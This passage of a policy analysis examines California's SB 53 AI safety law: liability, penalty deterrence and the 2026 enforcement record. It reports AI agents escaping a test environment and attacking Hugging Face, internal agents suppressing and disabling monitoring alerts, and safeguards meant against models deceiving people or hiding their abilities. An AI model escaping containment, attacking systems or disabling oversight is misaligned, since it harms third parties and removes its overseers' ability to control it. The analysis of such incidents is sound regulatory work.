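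The published framework could make a negligence case easier to prove. If someone used Alder's model to make a biological weapon, the victims' families could sue and show the jury that Alder considered 30 days of testing appropriate but allowed ten. Courts often accept a company's own safety rules as evidence of what counts as reasonable care, though breaking them isn't automatically negligent. The families might also argue that the court should presume negligence because SB 53 made the promise legally binding. California allows that presumption for some violations of safety laws, but it fits awkwardly with a rule that the defendant wrote for itself.

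Even with this evidence, the families would have to prove that the missing 20 days mattered. Alder would argue that the laboratory found nothing in ten days and would have found nothing in 30, and that the person who released the weapon caused the deaths. Such cases could take years. A catastrophe on the scale SB 53 addresses could also cost more than the company is worth, and beyond that point larger potential damages add no deterrence.

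Lawsuits also give companies another reason to write vague frameworks like Birch's, because a future jury would have less to compare their conduct with.

SB 1047 would have made several of these arguments easier. AGORA's copy refers to a duty of reasonable care and requires courts to consider the quality of a developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with other developers' protocols for similarly powerful models. The Attorney General could have sought injunctions, damages and punitive damages. The bill would also have voided contract terms that shifted liability onto users and, in some circumstances, let courts hold affiliated companies liable if they had arranged their corporate structure to avoid paying. But it gave the right to bring these suits to the Attorney General, so victims would still have had to sue under existing law.

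SB 53 keeps only a sentence in its findings, which says collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. A plaintiff could quote that sentence, but it imposes no duty.

### Would exposure do the rest?

Supporters can accept nearly all of this arithmetic and still defend the modest fine. SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, so its penalty only needs to be large enough to make companies disclose. Customers, investors, employees and courts can then react to what they learn, so most of the deterrence in the formula comes from C.

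The bill's backers also argued that the gain from breaking the law is small. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, the Secure AI Project and its allies called the requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". If a company would test its models anyway, a small fine is enough to keep it testing.

This argument is persuasive for ordinary times. But competition can erode voluntary practices, as Anthropic warned when it backed the bill, so G rises when a company is under the most pressure. A fine that is usually adequate may therefore fail to deter a company in the week before a rival's launch.

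Critics can also reply that C is large only if people find out, which is less likely when reports are confidential and there is no auditor. The working group behind the bill did expect disclosure to start a "race to the top" on safety, but in the passage the committee quoted, the group attributed that effect to transparency combined with outside verification.

Research on corporate misconduct supports both sides. Karpoff, Lee and Martin's *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008) studied American companies that regulators had pursued for misstating their finances. On average, the companies' reputational losses, estimated from their share prices, were about seven and a half times their total legal penalties. If SB 53 worked the same way, a company fined $1 million would lose more from the damage to its reputation than from the fine.

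But in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that companies that broke environmental rules lost market value roughly equal to their legal penalties, with little sign of any extra loss from damaged reputation. This is probably because investors and customers punish a company for cheating them but care less when it harms strangers. Catastrophic AI risks fall largely on strangers, so a company that quietly shortens its testing for biological weapons risks might lose little beyond its legal penalty, as the polluters did. One that lies to customers about its security might suffer as in the first study. Neither study covers AI companies, and share prices can't directly measure reputational losses at those that aren't publicly traded.

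Research on disclosure is more encouraging for SB 53's supporters. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, examined a rule that made larger water suppliers mail yearly quality reports to their customers. In Massachusetts, suppliers required to mail the reports reduced their drinking water violations by 30% to 44%. The reports worked without a new fine for dirty water, which is close to what supporters hope for from SB 53. But those customers drank the water, and they could learn from the reports when their supplier had broken government limits. Someone who reads an AI company's transparency report learns how the company rated its own model against thresholds it also chose.

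## What happened when the law met real incidents in 2026?

By early December 2026, eleven months after SB 53 took effect, the Attorney General had not publicly sought a penalty under it, and there was no sign that any court had imposed one. There had been occasions to seek one. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, and in July OpenAI's experimental models attacked another company. The state sued OpenAI over the attack, but under older, more general laws.

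### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. CEO Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework requires special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, said OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

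OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were needed only when a model had both high cybersecurity risk and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that the model lacked this ability, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

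This is close to the made-up case of Birch, the developer with the vague framework, except that here the two sides disagree about whether the promise was vague. OpenAI did grade its own homework in this case, since it wrote the rule, interpreted it, designed the tests that decided whether it applied, and had its own Safety Advisory Group confirm the result.

OpenAI could also have easily avoided the dispute under SB 53 by changing its framework before the release and publishing the new version with a justification. Instead, it explained its reading of the framework in the safety report released with the model. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

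If the case reached court, the ambiguity would probably help OpenAI more against a charge of misleading the public than against a charge of breaking its framework, because SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith but has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. Nolan suggests fines could reach millions of dollars, but that would take several violations, and a court might well treat one set of missing safeguards as a single violation.

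The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public action followed. So the complaint remains an unresolved accusation.

### Why Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face and announced it on 21 July.

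State officials said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The enacted law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the reason is clear from comparing the attack with each of them:

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, changes to or theft of a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or bodily injury | No known injury |
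| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | Far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there was no known injury |
| A frontier model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

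The models did almost exactly what lawmakers had worried about. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control, but this attack did too little damage to meet that definition. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

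The state's position is weakest on deception, the only item that doesn't require harm to anyone. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so the exception for tests doesn't clearly apply. An attack that ran for days without the developer noticing also seems like decent evidence of increased risk. But a model can break out of a closed environment or defeat a control without deceiving anyone. The state's reading is defensible, though a stricter regulator could have argued the other way.

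A later episode fits the deception item better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents used deception and the risk was serious enough, OpenAI had 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services. Incident reports are confidential, so the public can't find out whether it did.

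Even if the incident fell below the reporting threshold, OpenAI could still have violated other parts of SB 53. A large developer must follow its framework whether or not anyone gets hurt, and the framework must cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models. If OpenAI's SB 53 framework promised continuous monitoring of internal tests and the company didn't do it, the Attorney General could seek a penalty for that alone.

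### Wiener and OpenAI both want a stronger law

Senator Wiener responded to the attack by arguing that Newsom should have signed the stricter SB 1047 in 2024. He has a good case on reporting. SB 1047 would have required a developer to tell the Attorney General within 72 hours about an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. These incidents included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls. The Hugging Face attack would very likely have counted, provided the models were large and expensive enough for the bill to cover them.

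It is much less clear whether SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but that is little use when the developer doesn't know the model has escaped. It would also have required them to take reasonable care before and during training, which might have led OpenAI to build a stronger test environment.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted the law to require monitoring of new models during training and evaluation, to catch serious incidents such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. These are the right stages to cover, since the July attack happened during an evaluation.

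But the request might also suit OpenAI commercially. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that one expert suspects new rules would hinder competitors and protect OpenAI's head start. OpenAI said its new safeguards had required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A rule requiring such safeguards would cost less for a company that already has them than for competitors that don't.

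The suspicion is reasonable, but how much it matters depends on which companies the rule would cover. If the new duties applied only to companies above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, they would burden OpenAI's largest rivals, which can afford them, but not start-ups. If they applied to every frontier developer, small competitors would have good reason to complain. A rule can also be good even if it helps the company that proposes it.

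OpenAI's remarks about cost also bear on whether SB 53's penalties deter companies. If proper monitoring delays frontier research, a company could gain far more by skipping the monitoring than it would lose from the maximum penalty.

### The Attorney General's lawsuit

In September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and on 30 September he served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI. His office wrote in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws.

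The subpoena showed how hard it can be for the state to get information that companies aren't required to submit. OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages that described some of the incidents in general terms, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office. Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling.

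California's attorney general sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without proper safeguards and misled customers and the public about its precautions. At a press conference that day, he said companies can't test AI dangerously just because it is new, any more than they could with a new car or toy (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

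The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance provisions of the Civil Code, and its introduction doesn't mention SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices, among others, so the state could still use a breach of SB 53 to support that claim. But Bonta seeks the Unfair Competition Law's penalty of $2,500 per violation.

The state may have chosen Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance claims because they let it ask a judge to change how OpenAI tests its models, which SB 53's penalty clause doesn't. Those claims also don't depend on what OpenAI promised in one document. The complaint accuses the company of ignoring its own policies. *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary from Headwaters Wire, identifies the broken promise as continuous monitoring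 under the Preparedness Framework. By July, though, OpenAI had made that framework its voluntary policy, so SB 53's duty to comply wouldn't have applied unless the company's SB 53 framework contained the same promise.

It takes 400 violations at $2,500 to equal one maximum SB 53 penalty, or 200 if both defendants are liable for each. The total therefore depends on what the court counts:

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum if both defendants are liable |
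|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI acknowledged | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | About 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each customer misled about safety | 100,000 (invented) | $500 million |

If a court counted violations as narrowly as possible, OpenAI would owe less than a single maximum penalty under SB 53. So the general law isn't automatically harsher, though it could be far more expensive if the court counted misled customers. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could deter companies better than a fixed fine because it takes away what they gain from a violation.

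News reports give different numbers of incidents because they count different things. According to the complaint, as reported by Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The incidents may have varied widely in seriousness, and the totals don't show how many came close to meeting SB 53's definition.

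OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since July, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for spotting agents that act against instructions. His point about other labs is fair, but it doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions.

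Advocacy groups brought a broader case the same month. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the fund and three other groups, including Public Citizen, seek a court order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, and they must show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult for groups worried mainly about future disasters.

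### Was SB 53 too narrow, or never meant to work alone?

These events support two readings of SB 53. One is that the law failed its first serious test. AI agents attacked another company without human direction, their developer didn't notice, and SB 53 didn't require a report. When the Attorney General finally acted, he used laws that weren't specific to AI.

On the other reading, California's laws worked together as they should. Legislators wrote into SB 53 that it doesn't limit remedies under existing law, and Bonta used those remedies less than four months after OpenAI announced the attack. They allow him to seek court orders and recover profits, which SB 53's penalty clause doesn't. He is also comparing OpenAI's conduct with its published safety promises, roughly as supporters of disclosure had hoped, although OpenAI was publishing such promises before SB 53 existed.

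The defense is persuasive on penalties and liability but much weaker on how the state finds out about problems. The state heard about the July attack because the victim noticed it and OpenAI announced it. Bonta's investigation got OpenAI to acknowledge dozens of incidents it hadn't disclosed publicly, but he opened it only after the attack. SB 53 was supposed to provide early warning, but its definition of an incident mostly covers cases where someone has already been hurt.

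Even the defense on penalties depends on an undecided case. Public nuisance law protects a community's shared rights, and it's uncertain how a judge will apply it to experiments inside an AI company. If the state loses, the gap that general law was supposed to fill will look much larger.

### What California may do next

Governor Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 in September 2026. An executive order can direct state agencies and ask for recommendations, but only legislation can widen SB 53's definition of an incident or raise its penalties. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) notes that Newsom had also signed bills on independent audits by the middle of that month. But neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires frontier developers to hire an auditor.

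The proposals introduced in December go further. Senator Josh Becker and Bonta are backing the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would cap the share of computing power that the biggest labs may use for recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build better AI. The bill targets the five fastest-moving labs and would require independent reviewers to verify their monthly safety reports, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The Office of Emergency Services, which mostly receives reports under SB 53, would adjust the caps every quarter.

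That would be a big change, because the state would set its own limit instead of asking companies to describe theirs. But the cap would apply to the *share* of computing power, so a lab that doubled its total could also double the amount it used for self-improvement. The cap might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack either, which came out of a cybersecurity evaluation. Verified monthly reports would have been more likely to reveal the earlier signs that Bonta says OpenAI missed.

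Washenko reports that the Assure Act would place third-party safety auditors inside major AI companies and extend California's rules to more companies and to model development. Covering development responds more directly to the July attack, which happened before release. Auditors inside a company can also see more than the yearly auditors in the clause that lawmakers deleted from SB 53. But they may become too friendly with the people they audit, so it matters who chooses and pays them and whether they can report directly to the state.

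KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package of bills announced on 7 December that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. Of these, mandatory safety standards would do the most to address the complaint that companies set their own standards.

OpenAI's proposal and the two named bills would affect the four claims in the critique differently:

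| Claim | OpenAI's August proposal | Keeping Human Control of AI Act | Assure Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies write the standard | Sets monitoring and security duties during development | Sets a state limit on computing for self-improvement | Extends the rules to development and more companies |
| Nobody outside has to check | Monitoring alone adds no outside check | Requires independent verification of monthly reports | Puts outside auditors inside companies |
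| No liability for harm | A breach of the new duty could help a negligence case | Verified reports could become evidence | Auditors' findings could become evidence |
| The penalty is small | Monitoring alone doesn't raise it | Verification makes violations easier to catch | Auditors make violations easier to catch |

Caps and auditors would mainly help with standards and checking, the two claims that are about companies grading their own homework. They wouldn't by themselves give victims a new right to sue or raise SB 53's $1 million penalty ceiling. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign any of these bills that the legislature passes.
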